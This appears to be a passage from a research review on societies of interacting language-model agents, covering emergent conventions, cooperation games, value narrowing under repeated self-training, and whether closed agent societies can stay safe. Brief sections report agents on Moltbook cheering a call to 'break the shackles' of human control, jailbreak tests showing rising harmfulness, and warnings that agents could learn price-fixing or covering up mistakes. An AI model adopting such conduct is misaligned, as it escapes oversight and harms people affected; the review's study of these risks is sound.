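A majority vote can be wrong even when some members of the group have the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent and the best model on 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries beat the best single judge by just 0.06 percentage points, and debate never improved on its strongest member.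 Identifying the judge who is right requires a better judge or outside evidence rather than more judges.

The voting theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which a moral question that divides people may not have.

### What a closed simulation can still teach

These arguments rule out less than they may seem to. The data-processing inequality rules out learning facts about people that no model, prompt or other input contains. It still allows a model to make better use of norms it already knows, correct careless answers and copy a teacher that knows more. Iterated learning suggests that if copies of a model keep learning from one another, the influence of the starting examples will fade and the model's own preferences will take over, but only under assumptions that a single round of training doesn't meet. Because their errors are correlated, a hundred personas don't provide a hundred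 independent judgements, though repeated attempts can still remove random mistakes.

These arguments don't prove that a closed society of models must become unsafe, a stronger claim that needs further assumptions. Pang and colleagues' theorem about MATRIX doesn't conflict with the information argument, because it compares how well two kinds of critique work, not how much the model knows about people.

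A developer can use a simulation to get a model to take account of the cashier, the neighbour or the child who can't sleep, if the model has learned enough about such people to play them. If its training data contains nothing that reveals how the villagers view notes through the door, adding agents or rounds won't supply that view. The developer has to ask the villagers or find a record that reveals what they think.

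## Experiments on norms that arise among interacting models without training

Copies of one model can't learn anything new about people by talking to each other, but they might still settle on a norm that none of them favoured at the start. That would count against the view that a simulated society only repeats its base model. Several experiments test whether this happens with models whose weights never change, so any norm has to form and persist in the text that the agents read.

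### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used the naming game, a standard way to study how people come to agree on a word. A typical group had 24 agents, all running on the same model. The program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.

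Each agent's prompt includes its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt tells the agent to collect as many points as possible, but it describes a two-player game and never mentions a group. Agents get no reward for agreement across the whole population.

The experiments used three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most early pairs failed to choose the same letter, but then one letter became more common, and soon every agent was choosing it. All the models except Llama 2, the oldest, had a shared convention by the 15th round. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement.

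When the list contained the whole alphabet, groups settled on A, which single agents already overwhelmingly preferred, so the result only reflects the base model's existing preference. More surprisingly, when the researchers offered just Q and M, most groups settled on M even though agents with an empty memory chose the two letters about equally often.

| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
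|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7 per cent | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8 per cent | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2 per cent | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1 per cent | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Llama 3 agents chose M slightly less often than Q at first, but every group ended on M. The evidence for Claude is much weaker, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

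### Where the preference comes from

The bias appears in how agents respond to a mixed history. Take two Llama 3.1 agents, Ana and Ben, with mirror-image experiences. (The probabilities are the measured ones.)

In round one, Ana plays Q and her partner plays M, while Ben plays M and his partner plays Q. Both lose points. An agent that fails nearly always switches to its partner's letter, so in round two Ana plays M and Ben plays Q. Each has a new partner who happens to play the letter they just dropped, so both fail again.

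Each has now tried both letters and failed with both. Ben chooses M 85 per cent of the time, but Ana chooses Q only 45 per cent of the time. These rates would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. If the two meet in round three, they match on M with probability 0.55 × 0.85, or about 47 per cent, and on Q with probability 0.45 × 0.15, or about 7 per cent. Agents almost always repeat a letter that has just succeeded, so M becomes more common. Other agents then meet M more often, which increases its advantage.

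Flint Ashery and colleagues found the same kind of bias in a version of Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained, so instruction tuning can't be the whole cause.

It is debatable whether M counts as a norm that no member favoured. No agent favoured it when asked before any interaction, but the researchers measured the probabilities above by giving single agents particular memories, so the bias was already present in the model's reactions and interaction brought it out. Still, a simple test of the model would have missed the group's result. After one interaction, Llama 3.1 agents leaned very slightly towards Q, so a forecast made at that point would have picked the wrong letter.

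A follow-up by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, reports that interaction can amplify a model's individual biases, introduce new ones or override its preferences. The effect of group size differs between models, and bias does not simply increase with the number of agents.

### Overturning a convention

Once a group had agreed, Flint Ashery and colleagues introduced committed agents, which always played the other letter. With too few of these agents, the group ended up in a mixed state. The share needed to convert everybody ranged from 2 to 67 per cent of the group. Earlier experiments with people supported a threshold of about 25 per cent. The Llama 3 figures come from larger groups with shorter memories, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

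M was harder to overturn than Q for every model except Claude. Llama 3.1 groups that started with everyone on Q drifted to M without any committed agents. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that, as groups grow, the threshold approaches the value that a mathematical model of the game predicts.

### Could the models simply know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the agents may only be reproducing published research. They showed the game's rules to 14 models. Most recognised it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move, and many predicted that players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also point out that the simulation's code makes agents keep the last word they matched on, which favours further matches.

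In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend that rule as a standard part of the naming game. They also asked the models whether they were facing one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. An agent that kept playing its first successful letter, as the models recommended, would hinder agreement across the group, because different pairs start with different letters. Agents following a memorised script also would not give up an established convention when a minority kept playing something else.

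The reply seems right that knowing about coordination games could explain why a group converges but not why it converges on M, which is the most important point here. It's harder to rule out that this knowledge helps the agents converge. Barrie and Törnberg argue that only a completely new game or strict control of the training data could settle that.

Newer models show a similar tension between the group and its members. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures how likely an agent is to adopt an opinion given how many others hold it, and separates the pull of the majority from the model's own bias. It tested the effect of group size with GPT-5 mini, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B in groups of 20 to 500 agents. In larger groups, the pull of the majority tended to stay the same or grow slightly, while the model's own bias tended to shrink. A large group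 may therefore be at least as likely as a small one to get stuck on an opinion that its members would reject on their own.

### Generosity passed between generations

An agent gives up nothing by choosing M, but in the donor game, cooperating means giving away units. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used this game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Each of 12 agents starts with 10 units. In every round the program pairs them up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives up, so a gift of 20 units adds 40 to the recipient's holdings. If everyone always gave everything, average holdings would reach 30,720 units after 12 rounds.

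An agent never meets the same partner twice, so a gift can benefit the donor only through reputation. The donor sees what the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, what the recipient's partner in that turn had given before, and so on for up to three rounds.

After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again. Each run lasts ten generations, and Vallinder and Hughes did five runs per model.

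Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose average holdings rose reliably over the generations. Holdings fell in all five runs with GPT-4o, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash they sometimes rose and then crashed. Claude also failed to build up cooperation in two of its five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 44 and 47 per cent of its units in those two runs, and 50 to 54 per cent in the three successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that initial giving must pass a threshold for cooperation to build up, but five runs are too few to establish this.

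The strategies also became more elaborate. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to begin by giving 40 per cent, while one in the tenth planned to begin with 62 per cent and then use a weighted formula, penalties for ungenerous partners and a bonus for the final rounds. The bonus could never apply because agents don't know when the game ends. In the printed examples for GPT-4o, the opening gift fell from 20 per cent to 6 per cent.

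In another version, donors could punish a recipient by giving up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. This option raised the holdings of Claude agents, who used it in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. It left Gemini agents, who used it in 14 per cent, much poorer.

Something other than selection may have made Claude's societies generous. In the best run, new Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents often gave less. If a model shifts every strategy it rewrites towards its own default, generosity would change over the generations even if survival were random, much as chains of learners drift towards their shared prior. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a neutral condition without selection in a different game. The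 same control in the donor game would show how much of Claude's cooperation came from selection among its agents.

All three models are long out of date, so their ranking says little about current ones. Later work has moved on to whether such behaviour depends on the prompt. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), the experimental conditions changed how much agents contributed in all four families of models tested: GPT, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The study then replaced motivating descriptions of cooperation in the prompt with more neutral ones. With Mistral the effect kept its direction but became less certain. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that formed more complex norms, such as metanorms, through dialogue alone. (A metanorm is a norm about enforcing norms, for example that people should rebuke those who let cheats off.)

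### Safety instructions in English and Japanese

Developers can also try to give a group good norms through its prompts. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, reports that this can backfire. Ten Llama 3.3 70B agents play residents of a facility whose supervisor becomes more coercive, including sexually, over 15 turns. Between zero and ten of the agents get an extra instruction to protect the vulnerable and refuse to take part in harm. The conversation is in English or Japanese, but the instruction is always in English.

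Fukui measures the outcome with an index of "collective pathology" that rises with sexual words and with private thoughts written in brackets or asterisks, and falls with protective words. Compared with groups where no agent had the instruction, groups where all ten had it scored 1.84 standard deviations lower in English but 0.77 higher in Japanese.

Fukui's explanation is that protective remarks in Japanese mostly appealed to group harmony, along the lines of "let's support each other". Such appeals made up about 89 per cent of protective remarks in Japanese, with or without the instruction, compared with 41 per cent in English, where agents more often defended a particular person or tried to change the procedure. More protective talk in Japanese therefore meant more appeals to harmony, which left the coercion unchallenged. In a later experiment, agents instructed to address people by name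 used more names but still appealed to harmony almost as often.

The evidence for a harmful group effect is thin. Bracketed thoughts raise the index, even though writing down a private worry harms no one. When Fukui extended the test to 16 languages, the index rose or did not clearly fall in eight of them, and differences in private thoughts accounted for the split between these and the other eight. In Japanese groups with five instructed agents, those five scored higher than the others, so the rise may come more from how each instructed agent writes than from anything the group did together.

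The backfire in Japanese also didn't recur with GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-Next-80B, but the comparison is hard to interpret because the instruction didn't reliably increase protective vocabulary in those models. The abstract describes all four studies as preregistered, but the study in which the reversal was discovered was exploratory. The safer conclusion is that developers who test a group's instructions only in English may miss how they work in another language.

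### Conventions, values and memory

Agreeing on M solves a coordination problem, but agreeing on Q would have solved it equally well. Moral norms often require people to give something up, and people can argue about whether a norm is good. The donor game comes closer to this because donors give up units. But its prompt gives every agent the goal of ending up with as many units as possible, so generosity in the game is a means to that goal.

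A group's new norms can also be bad. The same process that leads a group to settle on one letter could spread a habit of covering up mistakes, and Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents representing different firms might learn to cooperate by fixing prices.

These norms also exist only in the agents' prompts. If a developer clears the memories of 24 agents that have agreed on M, their next choices will again split about evenly. The tenth generation's generosity in the donor game likewise depends on the strategies the program copies into each prompt. A norm outlasts the conversation only if somebody keeps supplying the record or trains a model on it.

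### Training on a norm that a group has formed

Researchers could connect this work to the training methods by letting a norm form in a group, fine-tuning a model on the record, and testing whether the norm persists in new settings. The letters F and J would be a good starting point, because 24 of 40 Llama 3 groups settled on F and the rest presumably on J. One copy of Llama 3 could be trained on the records of F groups and another on those of J groups. Since both copies would learn from the same game, they would differ only in which letter their groups had happened to agree on.

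If each copy then started with an empty memory and still chose its own group's letter first, training would have stored the convention. The researchers could next change the payoffs, retell the game as a story, or pair the model with partners that always choose the other letter.

To test for something closer to a value, researchers could run the donor game many times with an open model, then train separate copies on its most generous and its meanest societies. They would then test each copy on a different dilemma, such as sharing water in a drought, with no inherited advice in the prompt. They should also train another copy on equally generous strategies that a single agent wrote alone. Without that control, the result could show that models learn generosity from generous examples, but not that the society contributed anything.

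A brief search found no experiment of this kind, though one may well exist. SANDBOX trained a model on a society's record, but its rating prompt supplied the criteria, and in Tennant and colleagues' games the researchers wrote the moral rewards. The closest recent work is *NormGym* (2026), which fine-tunes models on tasks about norms and then tests them in a social setting with norms they haven't seen. The most effective training combined choosing actions with judging another agent's conduct. It raised joint success, which apparently means completing the task while following the norm, from zero to 13.7 per cent. The percentages fit a test of 51 runs, in which 13.7 per cent would be seven successes. A newcomer to a group has to revise guesses about its norms after seeing how others behave, but the trained models still hardly ever did this.

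## Repeated rounds of training and the narrowing of values

After training a model on a simulated society's record, a developer can put it back into the society, collect a new record and train again. If people add nothing new, this is a closed loop. A preference too slight to matter in one round may then build up, because each round trains the model on answers that the previous round made more likely.

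### Narrowing and the changes that resemble it

Value narrowing is a shrinking of the range of moral views in a model's answers. Suppose a user asks whether to turn down a job abroad to look after an ageing father. At first, the model puts the father first in 60 per cent of its answers and the job first in 40 per cent. If it puts the father first in 95 per cent of its answers after several rounds of training, its values have narrowed.

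Other changes are easy to confuse with narrowing. If the answers all come to open with the same sympathetic sentence but still divide 60 to 40, only their wording has become less varied. Conversely, *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) points out that a model can use a broad vocabulary and still convey one meaning. If the shares swap, so that 60 per cent of answers favour the job, the model's values have drifted but their range is as wide as before. If some answers start to suggest emptying the father's bank account, the model has become less safe, though its range of views has, if anything, grown.

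Narrowing can also be an improvement, as when it removes the answers about the bank account. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, accept that training after pretraining should make answers less toxic and more accurate, which reduces the set of likely answers. They worry about the perspectives that disappear along with the bad answers. Somebody therefore has to decide which views should be kept before anyone can measure harmful narrowing. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity has meaning only in a stated context, and wants the people affected to say which differences matter to them.

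### How a slight preference builds up

Say a simulated judge slightly prefers answers that put the father first, and each round of training multiplies the odds of such an answer by 1.5. The odds start at 60 to 40, which is also 1.5, so after $n$ rounds they are

$$1.5 \times 1.5^{\,n}$$

After five rounds the odds are about 11.4 to 1, so the father comes first in 92 per cent of answers. The judge never becomes more extreme, and no single round moves the share by more than about nine percentage points.

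The table compares this loop with three ways of restraining the model. Each figure is the percentage of answers that put the father first, assuming that people divide 60 to 40 and that the model exactly reproduces the shares in its training data.

| What the developer does in each round | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains only on the answers the judge favours | 69 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
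| Keeps all earlier data, starting with an equal-sized human batch | 65 | 72 | 76 | 100, very slowly |
| Makes fresh human answers 20 per cent of the data | 67 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Penalises distance from the starting model | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 |

Keeping the old data slows the narrowing but doesn't stop it, because the human batch becomes a shrinking part of the data. Including a fixed proportion of fresh human answers does stop it, but at 81 per cent, still well above 60. If half the data came from people, the share would settle at about 68 per cent.

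With the penalty used in RLHF and DPO (last row), training multiplies the reference model's odds by a fixed factor, here 1.5. If the starting model remains the reference, every round multiplies the same original odds, so the share stays at 69 per cent. But if the developer makes the newest model the reference each time, the factor compounds and the result is the same as in the first row. A developer can therefore use a penalty in every round and still end up with a very narrow model.

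### Model collapse and preference collapse

Views can also disappear without a judge. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to model collapse, in which models deteriorate when trained on the output of earlier models. Parikh (2026) notes in *The One-Word Census* that such training destroys the rare parts of a distribution first.

The reason is largely sampling. Suppose 1 per cent of the answers about the ageing father propose that he move abroad too. If a developer samples 100 answers for the next round, the chance that none of them mentions this option is 37 per cent. A model trained only on a sample without it will probably not propose it in the next sample either. With 1,000 answers, the chance of missing it falls to about 0.004 per cent, so large samples delay the problem considerably.

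Later work made collapse look less inevitable. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models kept getting worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but that the error stayed bounded when each new batch was added to the original data. This is reassuring about accidental losses, but less so when a judge selects the answers, because a steady preference pushes in the same direction every round, as the second row of the table shows.

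Preference collapse can happen in a single round, even with a perfect reward model. Xiao and colleagues (2024) described it in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer one answer, 30 per cent prefer another, and the reference model gives both equally often. In the Bradley–Terry model, the scores then differ by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 1, the trained model gives the majority's answer 70 per cent of the time. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds become

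$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{10}\approx 4{,}800$$

and the minority's answer almost disappears. The raters' disagreement is still in the scores, but the training treats a moderate majority as a reason to give one answer nearly always. Even a $\beta$ of 1 reproduces the raters' split only because the reference model was evenly divided. If it had favoured the majority's answer 60 to 40, the trained model would give that answer 78 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that makes the model's answers match the raters' split.

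### A second simulation with MATRIX

Pang and colleagues tested whether their MATRIX-tuned model could keep improving. They had it simulate scenes before answering, as the base model had done earlier, but did not fine-tune it again. They also varied the data for the first fine-tuning. The table gives win rates against the base model on HH-RLHF, and scores out of ten on MT-Bench, the test of general conversation.

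| Data used for tuning | Win rate answering directly | Win rate after simulating a scene | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 92.0 per cent | 6.99 |
| Harmless answers | 89.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent | 6.50 |
| Harmless and helpful answers | 85.2 per cent | 63.3 per cent | 6.94 |
| Harmless and helpful answers, and simulation transcripts | 93.3 per cent | 95.6 per cent | 6.99 |

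The claim that the method allows "iterative self-improvement" rests on the rise from 93.3 to 95.6 per cent. The first figure matches the 84 wins and six losses that Pang and colleagues report elsewhere for the same comparison, if ties are left out. With about 90 decided comparisons, the rise amounts to roughly two more wins, which could easily be chance.

The fall to 21.4 per cent is much more informative. A model tuned only on harmless answers did well when it answered directly, but its answers became far worse than the base model's when it simulated a scene first. Perhaps it had become unwilling or unable to play a robber and describe what he does next. Adding helpful answers to the training data repaired part of the damage, and adding transcripts of the simulations repaired the rest. A round of training can therefore damage an ability that the next round depends on, and the developer may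 not notice from the model's ordinary answers.

None of these figures measures the range of values, so a model that gave everyone the same cautious advice about an ageing father could win just as often.

### Which stage of training loses the variety

Supervised fine-tuning, which MATRIX and part of Stable Alignment rely on, may narrow a model more than the preference stage does. Parikh gave 105 models 96 simple requests, such as to name a tree in one word, and repeated each request eight times. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers to the tree request, while about 31 per cent of people say oak first when naming a tree.

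To find out where in training this agreement arises, Parikh tested open models whose developers had published a version after each stage. These are the results for the largest, OLMo 3.1 32B:

| Stage | Answers that match the 105 models' most common one | Variety of answers (entropy, in bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 23 per cent | 3.19 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54 per cent | 1.35 |
| DPO | 58 per cent | 1.15 |
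| Reinforcement learning | 57 per cent | 1.09 |

An entropy of 3.19 bits corresponds to about nine equally common answers, and 1.35 bits to between two and three. The later stages had little effect. Two smaller models also changed most at the supervised stage, and in one of them the later stages moved the answers slightly away from the common ones.

Part of the first drop occurs only because the model is learning to answer at all. Parikh therefore also looked at the probabilities the models gave to the most common answers. The pretrained versions already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, and supervised fine-tuning didn't raise that share. So the models already favoured these answers before fine-tuning, which apparently made them give those answers more consistently. However, another study that Parikh cites used a different measure and found that the loss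 of variety happens during preference optimisation.

The loss isn't always permanent. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 were both trained from the same pretrained model. The first gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while the second did so in only seven. Later training evidently widened the range of answers again, though mostly by making the model less likely to repeat its most common answer.

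A model that always says "oak" when asked to name a tree could still see several sides of a family quarrel, because naming a tree involves no moral judgement. Peter and colleagues study a more relevant kind of variety, in the solutions that models propose to open questions about climate change. They compare pretrained and post-trained versions of eight model families and sort the solutions into 48 topics. For each topic, a statistical model estimates whether post-training made it more or less common, allowing for differences between model families and phrasings. Researchers could use the same method to track moral considerations, such as duty to parents or freedom to leave home, after every round of simulated social training.

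### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A loop can also run without changing any weights. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a version, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, then either adopted it or stopped. Most of the 54 runs were limited to 20 rounds. The task instructions either set no goal or told the model to make itself happier or better.

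Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first prompt onwards. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. But in 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of four groups of value words (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) appeared in one prompt and was missing from a later one.

The wording of a prompt is evidently a poor guide to the values a model shows in its behavior, so these results shouldn't be read as 22 cases of value narrowing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." This removed the words for helpfulness and uncertainty, yet the model's own tests showed no loss of ability compared with a 50-word version. GPT-4o, by contrast, kept its value words through 101 rounds of constant rewriting, but when Stroganov compared answers from before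 and after 20 of its changes, a blind judge couldn't reliably prefer either version.

The experiment also has a safeguard that repeated fine-tuning lacks. Every new prompt runs on the same weights, so the original model is involved in every round. Stroganov could still test five of the models without the loop, and each had ended with values closer to its own original ones than to any other model's. Chains of learners return to their shared prior in much the same way in iterated learning. A loop that changed the weights would have left no fixed model to return to.

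### When people are part of the loop

Fresh human data protects against narrowing only if the people who produce it haven't already taken their views from the model. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a loop in which a model and its users learn from each other. They define lock-in as a state in which some ideas become dominant and persistent while alternatives fade or vanish.

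In their mathematical model, one AI system and $N-1$ people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making new measurements, tells the AI system what they believe, and hears its summary of everyone's beliefs. The AI system gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the summary a weight of $\lambda_2$. The trouble is that the summary already includes the person's own earlier belief, which they then count again as if it were independent evidence. The group almost surely fails to reach the truth if

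$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1$$

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. If the product is 0.9, the recycled evidence shrinks by a tenth on each trip round the loop. A measurement may end up being counted about ten times, but new measurements eventually correct the error. If the product is 1.1, the recycled evidence grows by a tenth on each trip and soon outweighs the new measurements, which arrive at a steady rate, so everyone becomes certain of a wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust each member less as a group grows, so large groups don't necessarily cross the threshold.

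They also simulated the loop with 100 agents and an "authority", all played by GPT-4.1-Nano. The authority summarised the agents' opinions, and the agents then consulted it and updated their opinions. On the question of whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg damaged her legacy by staying on the US Supreme Court, the agents began in two camps but held nearly the same view after 200 rounds. The model's weights never changed during the simulation. Some convergence was to be expected, because the agents' instructions assigned them a level of trust in the authority.

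Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat. The ideas in people's messages became less diverse after new GPT versions came out, and stayed that way, though in some cases diversity increased. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or lead people to use a chatbot for different tasks.

### Can a closed society stay safe?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that a society of agents can't have three properties at once: continuous self-evolution (it keeps learning from its own interactions), complete isolation from human correction, and safety invariance (it stays aligned with human values throughout).

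They imagine an ideal distribution $\pi^*$, which gives every possible text the probability it should have by human standards of safety. $P_t$ is the distribution of the texts the society itself produces in round $t$, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|P_t)$ measures how far the society is from safety in that round. The proof has two parts.

The first argument applies the data-processing inequality from one round to the next, so an isolated society can't gain information about human standards. Wang and colleagues conclude that this information inevitably decays, but the inequality also allows it to stay the same. They also define the human standard, $\pi^*$, as one fixed distribution, which leaves no uncertainty to reduce, so the information is zero from the start. The argument makes sense only if the standard is treated as unknown. Even then, losing information wouldn't necessarily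 make conduct worse, since a model like MATRIX's base model doesn't use all the information it has.

The second part is about sampling. Safe answers that the society rarely gives will often be missing from the next round's training data, as in model collapse. Wang and colleagues then assume that training makes such answers even rarer when the data contains nothing similar. This assumption is plausible, but it implies only that a kind of safe answer tends to disappear if human standards give it real weight and the society almost never produces it. It doesn't imply that every closed society becomes unsafe.

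A simple counterexample shows the gap. Suppose 90 per cent of a society's answers are safe, and a judge fixed before the loop begins accepts every safe answer and half of the unsafe ones. Training on the accepted answers raises the safe share to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.1\times0.5}\approx 0.947$$

After five rounds it is about 99.7 per cent, even without outside correction. Wang and colleagues' framework allows for this sort of internal selection. But the judge has to remain right more often than not, and nothing guarantees this if training changes the judge along with everyone else. A closed society therefore has no guarantee of staying safe, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't show that staying safe is impossible.

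This society could still become narrow, and one of Wang and colleagues' own formulas helps to separate the two problems. They split the divergence into a part that depends on the total share of safe answers, a part that depends on how the safe answers are distributed, and a similar part for unsafe ones. Go back to the ageing father, and suppose that the ideal split is 60 to 40 but the society's answers divide 92 to 8. All of them are harmless. The divergence is nevertheless

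$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.92}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.08}\approx0.39$$

compared with zero before the loop began. By this definition, a society can lose "safety" without ever giving dangerous advice. That makes the claim easier to defend but less alarming than it sounds.

### What happened in the experiments

Wang and colleagues ran two self-evolving systems based on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds each. In one, a questioner sets problems for a solver, and reinforcement learning updates the weights of both. In the other, agents discuss topics and store summaries in a memory, which changes the text they read but apparently not their weights.

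After each round, the researchers tried to jailbreak the models with 50 harmful requests. In the system with weight updates, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and truthfulness on TruthfulQA fell. The system with a memory lost its resistance to jailbreaks more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster.

These are warning signs, but they don't show that isolation was responsible. A score of 3.6 out of 5 means that the attacks already worked well near the start. There was also no comparison run that added outside data to the same training. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning alone can weaken safety. A loop of setting and solving problems also has no obvious mechanism for preserving good conduct, whereas MATRIX includes critiques meant to identify harm.

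The rest of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Wang and colleagues present threads in which agents adopted an invented religion called Crustafarianism, applauded a call to "break the shackles" of human control, and kept repeating the same empty compliment. They chose these threads as illustrations, so the threads don't show how common such behaviour was or whether it increased. The threads also don't involve any training, only agents reacting to the text in front of them. Some of the interpretations seem harsh, too. In one thread, an agent posted what looked like a secret access key, and others advised replacing it immediately. That is good advice, but Wang and colleagues classify the exchange as a collusion attack because the agents also joined in the joke.

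None of the experiments measures the distribution of safe answers, which is the part of the formula that corresponds to value narrowing.

### Remedies

Using several judge models can help if their preferences differ. Suppose one judge multiplies the odds of putting the father first by 1.5 and another divides them by 1.5. If each supplies half the training data, the share after one round is about 59.6 per cent, almost unchanged from 60. If both judges favour the father, the share still rises. Developers should therefore choose judges that disagree on the questions at issue, not just judges from different companies. Parikh's 105 models came from more than twenty laboratories and still mostly answered "oak". Models trained for a particular subject may be more useful, as Peter and colleagues found that specialised models helped to preserve a broader range of perspectives on climate change.

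Another remedy is to preserve disagreement in the training data. If ten judges divide six to four, a developer can train on both answers in that proportion instead of keeping only the winner. In principle this prevents a majority from growing in every round. But simulated personas tend to be less varied than the people they represent, so the recorded split may be wrong from the start. Asking the judges to differ may not fix this. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44 per cent of the answers were durian and 34 per cent rambutan, so the models largely agreed on what counts as unusual. Wang and colleagues suggest making the agents' word choices more random, but Rios-Sialer cites evidence that this adds incoherence faster than novelty. Extra randomness also can't reliably bring back a view that the model has stopped expressing.

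Of these remedies, only human anchors add new information about people. The anchor could be a regular supply of human answers, or a fixed set of human judgements that developers check every round against. Where people disagree, it has to record the disagreement and not just the majority view. People also need to answer before they see the model's answers, or the developer may create the loop that Qiu and colleagues describe. An old collection of human answers has the advantage that current models can't have influenced it, though it may miss changes in people's views.

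A frozen judge, like the one PlurPO uses within its training, keeps the standard from shifting as the trained model changes. But a frozen judge can still be biased. In the example of the ageing father, the judge had the same slight preference in every round, and that was enough to reach 92 per cent. The trained model also gets more chances to learn the weaknesses of a judge that never changes. Freezing the reference model as well addresses the narrowing more directly, but it also limits useful changes.

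Wang and colleagues also propose, but didn't test, checking the society against its starting model every few rounds and going back to an earlier version if it has moved too far. This seems to conflict with their impossibility claim, because a saved copy of the starting model adds no new human input after the loop begins. The limit would also be hard to set. When an uncensored model stops explaining how to burn a car, it has moved far from its starting point, which was the purpose of the training. A single measure of distance can't distinguish this change from the loss of a reasonable view about ageing parents.

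Developers would need to measure the views directly. None of the studies by Pang and colleagues, by Wang and colleagues, or introducing SANDBOX and PlurPO did this over repeated rounds, though others may have. A suitable test would use several hundred dilemmas on which people are known to disagree. After each round, researchers would collect perhaps 50 answers to each dilemma and have people help group them by the view taken and the reasons given. They could then compare the share of answers in each group with the shares for the starting model and for a varied group of people.

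The test would also need to run the loop with a simulated society choosing the training answers, with a single judge choosing them, and with the program picking them at random. If the range shrank equally in all three versions, repeated fine-tuning would be the likely cause. If it shrank most with the society, the simulated judges would be adding to the narrowing. A fourth version with 20 per cent fresh human answers would show whether that share is enough to stop the narrowing.
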